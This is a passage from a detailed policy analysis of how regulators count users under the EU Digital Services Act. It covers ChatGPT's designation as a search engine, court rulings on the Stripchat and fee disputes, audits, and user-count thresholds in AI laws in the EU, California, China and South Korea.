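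Lorente and Gardhouse answer that users do supply their prompts, which OpenAI stores so that people can continue a conversation or return to it. On this view, ChatGPT is a hosting service for prompts. That may satisfy the definition, but it is an odd basis for regulation. The prompts are mostly private, while most of the worry about ChatGPT concerns its answers. Almost any online service that saves what people type would also count as a host.

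The *Zalando* judgment gives the Commission some help. The General Court accepted that information can still come from outside sellers after Zalando has reworked it, and a ChatGPT answer that summarises three newspaper articles also comes partly from other people. It can't be decisive that Zalando's partners had asked it to publish their products while the newspapers may have asked OpenAI for nothing, because most websites never asked Google to list them either. The remaining difference is that ChatGPT mostly replaces other people's words with its own, while Google mainly points users to the originals.

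Answers written without a web search are even harder to fit into the definition, but Lorente and Gardhouse argue that these should count too. They cite research suggesting that a language model retrieves some facts from its parameters in a way that resembles an index lookup, and they consider it formalistic to exclude people because of how the technology works.

The wider reading stretches the text a long way. Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, and a model that answers from training does not search any. The definition of an active recipient of a search engine requires exposure to "indexed" information, but the model's answer usually can't be traced to particular sources. The AI Act's recital also describes a chatbot that performs searches. On the wider reading, a company could operate a search engine with no connection to the web, as long as its model had learned enough from the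 web.

### What the Commission decided

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission treats it as a search engine because it answers what people ask, sometimes by looking for information online. PPC Land notes that the Commission's press release gives this reasoning in one paragraph. The decision itself presumably explains more, but the Commission's list still marked it "not yet available" on 6 November 2026.

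A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* had given a simpler reason, that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct people to a website if they ask. This is true but proves little by itself, since a newspaper article can also direct readers to a website. The stronger reason is that ChatGPT searches across the web in response to a query.

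It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, interprets it as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment for search. Even if that argument fails, they expect the assessment to examine the product in some depth, because the model's design affects how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

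The Commission's list names the designated service as ChatGPT, but this does not settle whether the duties cover all of it. The Commission also announced that it had designated WhatsApp, and private messages remained outside the designation. A WhatsApp user can see where Channels ends and messaging begins, whereas a single ChatGPT conversation can mix answers that use web search with answers that don't. For example, a person may ask about a medicine, receive an answer based on a web search, and then ask a follow-up question that the model answers without searching the web. If the duties covered only the first answer, OpenAI would have to assess the risks of only part of the conversation.

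The Commission could also have considered ChatGPT as a platform. Paying users can create custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and publish them for others to use. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that public custom GPTs meet the platform definition because they are information that users supply and OpenAI makes available to the public. Ordinary conversations do not meet the definition, even when shared through a link, because they are not listed in a public directory.

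Calling ChatGPT a platform would have required counting the people who used or published custom GPTs instead, and their number is unknown. Stan adds that the platform label would have given OpenAI the liability protection that EU law gives hosting services. These services are not liable for illegal content that their users supply, as long as they do not know about it and remove it promptly once they do. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are also hosting services, however, OpenAI may have that protection even if ChatGPT is labelled a search engine. In any case, the protection would be hard to apply to text that OpenAI's own model wrote.

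### Who is in OpenAI's count

OpenAI's help page gives the latest total, the period it covers and a statement that OpenAI calculated the total only to comply with the DSA, but it doesn't explain how. Outsiders therefore can't tell how OpenAI handles people who use ChatGPT without an account, how it removes duplicates, or whether the figure includes everyone for whom ChatGPT ran a search or only those who chose to search.

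Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the 159.1 million search users as "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU, but they give no total, so the share is unknown and could be large. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. If each query had a 46% chance of triggering a search, independently of the others, a person who sent five queries in a month would have a 95% chance of triggering at least one search (1 − 0.54⁵). The count would then include nearly all regular users.

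Real use is less evenly spread. Someone who only wants help with computer code or the wording of emails might send hundreds of prompts without a single web search, and so may be missing from OpenAI's figure. People who use ChatGPT mainly for company or advice may also be missing, although the risks that designated providers must assess include a service's effects on mental well-being.

Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because everyone has access to search and ChatGPT determines when it runs. The *Zalando* judgment gives this view only limited support. The Commission could presume that all of Zalando's visitors had seen partner offers because Zalando had no reliable way to tell who had. OpenAI can probably record which users triggered a web search, because searching is a separate step that relies partly on outside search providers. If its records are reliable, it has a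 good argument for counting only those users.

Whether ChatGPT's count includes all users or only search users affects its supervisory fee but not its designation, since it has far more than 45 million search users. The choice could determine whether a smaller competitor is designated. A chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU, of whom 40 million triggered a search, would exceed the 45 million threshold only if all its users counted.

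Even when ChatGPT searches the web, the user may not be exposed to indexed information, which the definition requires. ChatGPT may sometimes find nothing useful and answer from its training data, or use what it finds without showing a source. Counting every search would be safer for OpenAI, because the General Court tolerates overestimates more readily than underestimates.

### Other chatbots

ChatGPT is the only chatbot with its own entry on the Commission's list, which has none for Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the law firm Burges Salmon expects the makers of any assistant with live web search to study the ChatGPT designation closely. The Commission's reasoning also affects these companies well before they reach 45 million users, because a sizeable chatbot that counts as a search engine has to publish its user figure.

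A chatbot inside another service can come under the heavier duties even if its users aren't counted separately. The Commission source quoted by Agence Europe said that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Grok is the chatbot built into X, which the Commission designated in 2023. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems. People who read the AI summaries in Google Search are also already counted among its 364 million declared users.

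Lorente and Gardhouse report that Meta has introduced features that publicly share users' conversations with its chatbot, which arguably makes the chatbot an online platform. Its user count would then include everyone who read the shared conversations, even those who had never asked the chatbot a question.

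## How reported counts are checked

Under the DSA, a company can publish its user count before any outsider has checked it. Regulators can question the count or replace it with another, but they do not have to examine every one. Once the Commission has designated a service, its provider must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. But the user count matters most before designation, when only the regulators' optional checks apply.

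### Questioning a figure before designation

Article 24(3) allows the Commission or a national coordinator to obtain the user count that a site like Pexels doesn't publish. Either can also ask how long a visit must last to count, how many visitors the company removed as bots, and how it handled people who were not logged in.

The ban on including personal data in the answer protects visitors, but it also limits what a regulator can verify. The raw records behind a count are mostly visits linked to accounts, cookies or IP addresses, which EU data protection law usually treats as personal data. The regulator will normally see only monthly totals and a description of the method, and can't recalculate the count from those. It is therefore more likely to notice a bad method, such as leaving out everybody without an account, than a false monthly total.

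A coordinator that suspects a company of breaking the DSA has stronger powers. Under Article 51, it can demand information, inspect the company's premises (in some countries through a court) and ask staff for explanations. The Commission's investigative powers cover designated services, so before designation the authority best able to examine a company's records is usually the coordinator of a single member state. For most of the services now on the list, that is Ireland's coordinator.

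The Commission directs much of its own effort at services already in the top tier. In 2025 it sent designated providers more than 80 requests for information, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on the cost of enforcing the DSA.

### Penalties for a wrong figure

The DSA sets two maximum fines that could apply to a wrong count. Article 52 requires member states to allow fines of up to 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover for breaking a DSA obligation. The maximum is 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 74 lets the Commission fine designated services up to the same percentages if they acted intentionally or negligently.

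For a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the two maximum fines are €120 million and €20 million. Publishing too low a user count probably falls under the higher maximum, because the General Court in *Zalando* treated bad counting as a failure to follow the DSA. Misleading a regulator that asks about the count falls under the lower one. A company that ignores an order can also face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

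The Commission's 1% fine applies to answers given under its powers to investigate designated services. If an undesignated company misleads the Commission about its user count, the national authority would apparently have to impose the fine.

A breach can be hard to prove because there is no official counting method, so a regulator has to show that the company's choice was unreasonable for its kind of service. Inventing a number clearly breaks the rules, but a company that counts only visits of at least 40 seconds can point out that the General Court accepted minimums of up to 45 seconds for some services. None of the fines on X, Temu and AliExpress was for a user count.

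When the Commission doubts a reported figure, its more useful response in practice is to designate the service anyway. Article 33(4) allows it to rely on "any other information available", and it doesn't have to prove that the company acted in bad faith.

### Stripchat and the missing visitors

Technius, the Cypriot company that runs the adult live-streaming site Stripchat, put the site's audience at 31.8 million, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*. The Commission arrived at about 62 million and designated the site on 20 December 2023. It believed Technius had artificially lowered the figure by removing "bounce" visits, which are usually visits in which someone leaves after opening only one page.

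If bounces explain the whole difference, Technius removed 30.2 million people from its count, almost half of the Commission's total. Stripchat would have stayed below the threshold if Technius had been entitled to remove just over 17 million of them, or about 56%.

The General Court dismissed Technius's challenge on 14 October 2026 and, as Punto Informatico reports, accepted the Commission's method. This fits with *Zalando*, even though the Court had allowed platforms in that case to exclude accidental visits. A bounce shows only that someone didn't open a second page. A person who watches a live stream for ten minutes on the first page they open and then leaves has bounced under the usual definition, but has plainly seen what the site hosts. A minimum visit time would have identified accidental visits better.

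The Commission had ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, but the Court held that Technius still had an interest in bringing the case, according to the case summary in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). The German government, the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the free-speech organisation Article 19 intervened on the Commission's side.

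Stripchat's heavier duties ended four months after the Commission withdrew its designation, although Punto Informatico reports that the company must now comply with them. The past designation can still cost Stripchat money, and it is among the services contesting a supervisory fee decision that the Commission adopted in 2025.

Stripchat's release from designation is hard to reconcile with the figure of 62 million users on which the Commission designated it. The Commission can release a service only after a full year below the threshold of 45 million, so Stripchat must have been below it by about late May 2024, only five months after its designation. Either its audience fell by more than a quarter in a short time, or the Commission accepted a different counting method for the later period. If the method changed, a service could leave the top tier without losing any of its audience.

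### Other disputed counts

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, had declared 33 million EU users in 2023, but the Commission designated the site on the same day as Stripchat. Pornhub's challenge was still pending when Garot reviewed the cases in 2026. She reports that the Court removed the challenges by two other adult sites, XVideos and XNXX, from its register on 12 February 2026.

Courts can protect companies from a mistaken count by the Commission, but slowly. Technius sued about three months after its designation and waited roughly two and a half years for a judgment. Companies normally have to comply in the meantime, so a provider could spend years under duties that should never have applied if the Commission overestimated its service's audience. The legal scholar Steve Peers (2026) notes in an overview of the DSA that the courts refused to suspend Pornhub's and XVideos's duty to publish information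 about their advertisers. Amazon obtained a temporary suspension of the same duty, but the Court of Justice overturned it after the Commission appealed.

The messaging service Telegram has stayed off the list despite doubts about its figures. It declared 41 million EU users in February 2024. Six months later it said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. In August 2024, the Financial Times reported that the Commission's Joint Research Centre was examining whether Telegram had understated its audience.

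Telegram is harder to assess than Stripchat because most of what it carries is private messaging. As with WhatsApp, only its public functions, such as channels, could bring it under the rule. To designate Telegram, the Commission would need to know how many people in the EU use those functions, and Telegram has the best records of who uses them. A reliable estimate of its total EU users would not be enough.

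### Estimates from outside firms

To reject a provider's figure, the Commission needs another estimate, which it can buy from firms that measure online audiences for advertisers and investors. These firms typically observe a sample of people or devices, combine this with other data, and scale up the result to a whole country. Sensor Tower is best known for estimates of app use, and Similarweb for website traffic.

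The Commission used data from both firms to set the first supervisory fees, in 2023. Providers share the cost of supervision, so when one reports a low figure, the others pay more. The Commission decided it could not reliably compare the providers' own figures in the time available, because their methods differed and some had claimed confidentiality over how they counted. It therefore applied a single method, based on the outside data, to every service.

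The General Court rejected TikTok's argument that the Commission should have used the figures providers had reported and asked for more information where they were incomplete. The fee rules allow the Commission to use published figures, information it has requested, or any other available information, without ranking them. The Court noted that the DSA lists the same three sources for designation. The Commission can therefore probably also use outside estimates to designate a service, provided it gives the company 10 working days to respond.

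An estimate that is good enough for setting fees may not be good enough for designation. The General Court observed that a service's fee depends on its size relative to the others, not on its absolute number of users. Suppose two designated services have 100 million and 60 million users, and an outside firm overestimates both by 20%. The two companies still split the cost in the same proportion. But if the firm overestimates a service with 40 million users by the same percentage, it will report 48 million, and the service will wrongly appear to be over the threshold.

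The errors may also differ between services. If a firm adds its estimates of app users and website visitors together, it double-counts anyone who uses both. This inflates the figure for a service that people use on their phones and at work, but hardly affects one that exists only as an app. Such errors would distort the fees as well as the designations.

User counts are especially hard to check for hybrid services, which are only partly regulated. An outside firm may be able to estimate how many people visit Zalando's website, but it would have much more trouble telling which of them saw a partner's offer. Its estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of people using the regulated part than to a count of them. Such an estimate would be weak evidence against a company that, unlike Zalando, had good records of who used each function.

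One clear advantage of outside estimates is that the provider can't lower them by changing its method. The fee gives even YouTube a weak incentive to report a smaller audience. The European Commission charged €54.8 million in fees in 2025 for about two dozen services, an average of a little over €2 million each. A provider paying that average would save only about €100,000 by reporting 5% fewer users. Avoiding designation is worth far more, so the incentive to undercount is strongest for services with close to 45 million users.

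### Why the General Court annulled the fee decisions

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. On 10 September 2025, the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, in cases T-55/24 and T-58/24. The court did not object to the Commission using a common method, but held that the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act instead of an annex to each company's fee decision.

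Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission has to consult experts from every member state, and the European Parliament and the Council can then object to it. The Commission avoids that scrutiny if it sets the counting method in an annex to a fee decision. The General Court considered the calculation of average monthly active recipients (AMAR) too essential a part of the fee for the Commission to settle it this way.

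The Commission argued that the annex merely explained how it had processed the available data. The Court answered that a long document applying to every provider was a general method, whatever its purpose. The Commission also argued that it needed to protect business secrets and the measurement firms' confidential data. The Court found that the published annex did not contain this information either, so a delegated act would not have exposed it.

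As Garot concludes, the General Court confirmed that the Commission may rely on third-party estimates, but it didn't decide whether the estimates were sound. TikTok had also argued that the Commission's method conflicted with the legal definition of an active recipient and discriminated between platforms. The Court did not examine those arguments because it had already found a reason to annul the decision. A company designated based on Sensor Tower or Similarweb data could therefore still argue that the data measure something other than active recipients.

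The Court temporarily kept the effects of the decisions in place, so Meta and TikTok did not get their money back. The companies still owed a fee, and repaying it at once could have left the Commission without the means to supervise them. Garot writes that the Commission has one year from the date of the judgments to replace the decisions, but under the *TikTok* judgment the period starts only when the judgments become final.

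### The missing method

The Commission filed its appeal in the Meta case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. The Meta and TikTok appeals (C-744/25 P and C-745/25 P) were both pending when the Commission reported on its fees on 31 March 2026. Garot's review from later that year mentions no ruling on either.

Brandstätter and Bertuzzi reported for MLex in February 2026 that the Commission had made setting an official counting method a lower priority (*EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*). The evaluation of the DSA may not speed this up. The Commission's announcement of 4 December 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, lists several subjects for review, including which services the law covers, but does not mention user counts.

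The Commission doesn't need to wait for the appeals, since Article 33(3) already lets it adopt a counting method by delegated act. But the act would apply to every platform and search engine, and the Commission would have to settle questions it has so far left to providers, such as how long a visit must last to count and how to handle duplicates among people who are not logged in. It would also give companies a single official method to challenge in court. While the appeals are pending, the Commission can put off these disputes without missing a deadline.

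A shortage of staff is a more plausible explanation for the delay than a shortage of money. In 2025, the European Commission spent €42.6 million on the tasks that supervisory fees pay for, against a forecast of €58.2 million. About half of the difference came from lower staff costs, because the Commission recruited people later than planned. However, it did add 80 people to its DSA work that year.

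If the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in mid-2027, for example, the Commission would have until mid-2028 to comply. If the Commission won, it might be able to leave its counting method for fees in the annexes, and providers could keep using their own methods for the published figures. The Court of Justice's reasoning would then determine whether AMAR must still have one meaning throughout the DSA, as the General Court required.

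Disputes over the fees have multiplied. The European Commission counted eleven pending cases in March 2026, including the two under appeal, and six of the eleven concern decisions adopted in 2025. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat object to the user metrics and to how the Commission calculates profits across a group of companies. Zalando has also challenged its 2025 fee. In the *TikTok* judgment, the court warned that the lack of a delegated act could also affect the 2024 fees, so each further year without an official method adds decisions the Commission may have to replace.

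### The yearly audit after designation

The yearly audit under Article 37 of the DSA covers all the Chapter III obligations that apply to the provider, including the Article 24(2) duty to publish a user figure. After designation, an outside auditor must therefore check whether the provider meets that duty.

The auditor has much better access than a regulator that sends questions under Article 24(3). The provider must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. In principle, the auditor can read the code that produces the count, rerun it for a chosen month and compare the result with the published figure. It can also check whether the code wrongly excludes people, such as visitors who refused cookies.

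Because the provider chooses and pays the auditor, the DSA includes rules on independence. An audit firm can't provide other services related to the audited matters to the provider in the 12 months before or after the audit. It can't audit the same provider for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

A separate regulation, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, sets out how auditors must work. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the auditor prepares a plan and writes a report, and the provider then explains how it is responding to the recommendations. The auditor must reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, which in accounting means high but not absolute confidence. For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

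Published reports differ in how they present this work. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), management first states which provisions it believes it complied with, and independent accountants then give their own assessment. Google's report on Google Play (2025) has the same structure. X's report (2025) includes an appendix listing the auditor's tests, with their dates and findings.

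An audit may not reach a conclusion on every duty. The report published by X (2024) and prepared by the consulting firm FTI left out any obligation for which there was too little evidence to give any level of assurance. Article 37 allows such gaps if the auditor explains them. If a company kept poor records of its visitors, the auditor might therefore be unable to say whether its user figure was right.

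Auditors also need a standard to test against, and with the delegated act missing, two auditors could accept different methods for similar services. A provider may also write its own standard. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports in the first round disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined. If a company's benchmark for its user count is its own written method, an auditor can confirm that staff followed the method without showing that the method is sound.

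Another difficulty is deciding how large an error must be to matter. Auditors set a materiality threshold, and errors below it don't change their conclusion. A 5% error wouldn't matter for YouTube but could decide whether Roblox stays in the top tier. An auditor of a service near 45 million users should therefore tolerate much smaller errors, especially if they all push the figure in the same direction.

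The public may see less of the audit than regulators do. The provider must send the full report to the Commission and its national coordinator. It must also publish the report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information first. Google labels its published reports as non-confidential versions. A company has an obvious reason to remove details of how it identifies bots, since they could help people who run bots avoid detection.

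After a negative conclusion, the provider has one month to adopt a report on how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or to justify not following them, so the audit alone doesn't force a correction. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. A provider could resist criticism of its user count in the same way until the Commission decided to act.

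### Counts that no audit covers

The audits begin too late to test the user counts that lead to designation. The Commission designated YouTube in April 2023, but YouTube's first audit covered a period starting on 28 August, and the first round of audit reports appeared at the end of 2024. An auditor might find that the company had used the same faulty method all along, but the audit's conclusion would apply only to the later counts.

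An audit can still help show whether a service already on the list should stay there. If XNXX, which is right at the threshold, reported lower figures for a year and the Commission considered removing it, an audit could help show whether fewer people were visiting or the company had changed how it counted them.

Article 37 requires audits only of very large platforms and search engines, so a service that the Commission has not designated does not have to be audited, even if it has well over 45 million monthly users. ChatGPT was in this position for ten months. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work for the accounting firm KPMG, describe the duty as applying to platforms above that number, which is a reasonable shorthand but omits the need for designation.

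The gap matters more just below the threshold. Suppose two video sites each have 46 million users. One reports 46.5 million because it failed to remove some duplicates, and the Commission designates it. The other reports 44.5 million because it left out some visitors who should have counted. The first site now has to pay for an audit every year. The second avoids the audit because its error was in its own favour, and it only has to publish another figure within six months, for which it can use the same method again.

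A regulator could compare the second site's figure with an outside estimate, but this would probably not settle the matter. An estimate of 47 million with a 15% margin of error would mean the true number could be anywhere from about 40 million to 54 million. Stripchat was a much easier case because the Commission's figure was almost twice the company's. Outside estimates are much more useful for exposing large undercounts than small ones.

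Small undercounts also do less damage to the law's purpose. A site with 46 million users is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one with 44.5 million, so wrongly leaving it out of the top tier for a while may not harm many people. The omission is still unfair to competitors that count properly and therefore have to pay for audits and risk assessments. If a company keeps using a method that misses a fixed share of its audience, the number of uncounted users will grow with the service.

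Coordinators could look for warning signs without auditing every company, such as a user count that rises steadily for years and then levels off at 43 or 44 million, particularly if the company changed its counting method at about the same time. They would need exact figures and a description of the method for each period. Many services don't publish these, but Article 24(3) allows the coordinator to demand them.

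## AI rules that already depend on user numbers

AI laws in the EU, China and South Korea already refer to user numbers, but none of them uses the DSA's six-month average of active recipients. The EU's AI Act refers to registered users, China's rules on AI companions to registered and monthly users, and a South Korean decree to daily users. California used monthly "visitors or users" until it abolished its threshold on 30 September 2026. Crossing these thresholds also has different consequences, from a safety assessment to appointing a local agent.

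### The AI Act: users as one criterion among several

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, if those models pose a "systemic risk". Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, these providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu) allows two ways of classifying a model as a systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, and user numbers matter only for this decision.

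Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria for designating a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk, and two of them concern users (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under point (f), the Commission considers whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, and must presume that it does once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Point (g) is "the number of registered end-users", with no threshold.

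The presumption is much weaker than the DSA's rule. The Commission must designate a platform or search engine that reaches 45 million users, whereas having 10,000 business users satisfies only one criterion on a longer list. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the decision should rest on an "overall assessment" that also covers factors such as the model's training data, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission could therefore leave a model with 20,000 business users free of the extra duties and impose them on one with 3,000 for other reasons.

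The number of registered business users is also a rough guide to how many people a model affects. A bank that offers a model to five million customers is one business user, and so is a designer who works alone. A company that opened an account and only tried the model twice presumably still counts, but one that downloads an openly released model and runs it on its own computers may never register with anyone. Annex XIII doesn't specify how to count a company with several accounts, or what period the count should cover.

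It is also doubtful whether a large audience is enough without advanced capabilities. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact "due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but Article 3(65), which is binding, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The models behind the most popular chatbots probably exceed the computing threshold, so the Commission would need the user criteria mainly for smaller models with large audiences, whose providers would have the best legal argument against classification.

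### A proposal for measuring a model's reach

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a collection of studies by outside experts in October 2025 to inform how the Commission applies these rules (Joint Research Centre's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025)). One of them, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to count the users of each model. The proposal is not the Commission's position.

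Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A model that slants its answers about politics may barely influence any one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it. The model doesn't have to be especially capable, so a computing threshold could miss it. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think it is almost certainly causing harm already.

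They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it inputs. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an AI-written article. They exclude indirect exposure because almost every internet user would otherwise count toward every major model's reach, and the number would be useless to a regulator.

Each organisation that makes a model available would report three figures for it every month:

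- the number of registered users who sent the model more than N requests through an interface such as a chatbot
- the number of IP addresses from which people without accounts sent more than N requests
- the number of API users who made more than N requests

The regulator would choose the minimum, N. Röttger and colleagues suggest setting it above one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Under the DSA, one exposure in a month is enough to count someone as a user.

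The regulator would then add up the figures from all the organisations that offer the model. Suppose a developer's own chatbot has 4 million registered users and another million IP addresses, and 20,000 businesses use the model through the developer's API. One of them is a bank whose helpdesk serves 600,000 people. The total is 5.62 million. Without the bank's report, its customers would be counted only as a single API account. Including such customers is the proposal's main advantage over Annex XIII's threshold of 10,000 business users.

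Adding the reports together also counts some people twice. The bank appears once as an API user and again through its customers, and many of those customers may use the developer's chatbot at home. Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect to be negligible. That seems right for the 20,000 API accounts, but they give no estimate of how many people use the same model through more than one product. If all the bank's customers also used the chatbot, the total would be about 12% too high.

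They considered and rejected alternatives to companies' reports. Downloads, social media mentions and search traffic show that a model is popular, but not how many people in the EU use it each month. In surveys, people can say that they use ChatGPT, but they rarely know which version of which model answers them. The AI Act regulates models, so a survey about ChatGPT would not give the Commission the figure it needs.

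Counting users by model also complicates companies' reports. A chatbot may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, so a person who asks both kinds would count towards both. Developers also replace their models often, so the Commission would have to decide when an updated model is a new one whose count starts again. Another study in the collection addresses this problem.

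Röttger and colleagues leave the threshold open because nobody has the data to choose one. They expect a few models to have many millions of users and most to have few, and suggest that reach might become relevant once it is in the millions. Organisations would have to report once they had some thousands of users, a rule that Röttger and colleagues think would cover hundreds of them. The regulator could collect figures for several months before setting either threshold.

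That would be a better basis for a threshold than the DSA had, but it requires far more reporting. The Commission now deals with 28 very large services, while under this system hundreds of organisations, many of them outside the AI industry, would file monthly reports. The study also leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

### California: a threshold that lasted two months

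California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 with a threshold of one million monthly users, and the state removed that threshold on 30 September. The act requires companies to put hidden markers in images, video and audio that their AI systems generate, so that others can identify the material as AI-made. It also originally required them to offer a free tool for detecting content from their own systems.

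These duties applied to a "covered provider", meaning anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has "over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users". The quotations are from the statutory text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*.

"Visitors or users" is a broad category. It seems to include a person who opens a chatbot's home page and leaves without typing anything. The DSA's definition for search engines would exclude that person. On a literal reading, the million users don't have to be Californians, because the words about California describe where people can access the system. A chatbot with a million users in Brazil and a few hundred in Los Angeles would therefore have qualified.

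The count could also include people who never generated the regulated content. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the definition covers systems that generate text, although the duties apply only to images, video and audio. A chatbot could therefore pass the threshold because of people who used it only for text, and its provider would have to mark the few pictures it made.

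The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels could sue a company that broke the rules for $5,000 per violation. Each day counted as a separate violation, so breaking one duty for thirty days could cost $150,000. These officials would first have had to show that the company had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Companies did not have to publish those numbers, so the evidence would probably have come from the company's own records.

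SB 1000, the bill that removed the threshold, took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, with some exemptions. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the change as strengthening the act.

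The Senate passed the bill by 33 votes to 1, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) lists no registered opposition. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, wanted every creator of a generative AI system to be responsible for embedding the markers.

A size threshold fits this duty badly, because one small image generator can produce a convincing fake that millions of people see elsewhere. The committee's analysis also describes websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes and had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Many such sites could each stay below a million monthly visitors. SB 1000 also made the duties easier for small companies by letting them rely on another company's verification tool and dropping a requirement to offer users a visible label.

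California has kept size thresholds in other AI laws but measures size differently. AB 1609, a 2026 law on customer service chatbots, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). The law firm's summary of SB 1119, a new law on children's use of companion chatbots, mentions no threshold.

### China: a second safety check for AI companions

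China's rules cover AI services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication. Typical examples are AI companions and virtual partners. Five government bodies issued the rules on 10 April 2026, with effect from 15 July, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, notes that the rules exclude ordinary customer service, question-answering and work assistants because these don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

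A provider must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also do this when it launches the service, adds human-like functions or makes major changes using new technology, and when the service may threaten national security or the public interest. Authorities can specify further cases.

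The user threshold therefore works differently from the DSA's. A companion with 500 users already has to go through an assessment, and reaching 100,000 monthly users triggers a second. This makes staying just below the threshold much less of a problem, because a provider that undercounts its users avoids only the second assessment.

The two units also catch different services. Registered accounts accumulate over time, so an app that was briefly fashionable might have 1.5 million accounts but only 40,000 monthly users, and it would need an assessment because of its accounts. A newer app with 300,000 accounts and 120,000 monthly users would need one because of its activity. The trigger doesn't define what a person must do to count as active. This matters for AI companions because some message people first, and a provider could count everyone who received a message or only those who replied.

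Officials published a draft in December 2025 and consulted on it until 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*. The final version kept the same user thresholds. Mayer Brown (2026) say the draft required the assessment to include the number of users, how long they used the service, and their ages. For a service that might encourage emotional dependence, the length of use is probably more informative than the number of users. Latham & Watkins confirm that providers must file the final assessments with provincial regulators, who could compare a companion service's figures with any earlier report it has filed.

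### South Korea: daily users and a local agent

South Korea uses a user threshold to decide which foreign AI companies must appoint a local agent, who answers government inquiries and deals with safety reports. Under the decree that implements the AI Basic Act, a company without an address or office in the country needs an agent if it meets any one of three tests. As Shin & Kim set them out, the company had at least:

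- 1 trillion won in total revenue in the previous year
- 10 billion won in revenue from AI services in the previous year
- one million daily users in South Korea on average, over the three months up to the end of the previous year

A company also needs an agent if the government has fined it for disobeying a corrective order. The consequences are mild compared with the DSA's. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent at 30 million won, or about $21,000. Duties such as managing the risks of "high-impact" AI don't depend on the user number.

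A threshold based on average daily users is more likely to cover services that people use often. An AI companion with two million monthly users, 60% of whom open it on a typical day, has 1.2 million daily users and passes the threshold. A tax assistant with 20 million monthly users, about two-fifths of the country's population, falls below it if each person opens the assistant on only one day a month, because it then averages about 670,000 daily users.

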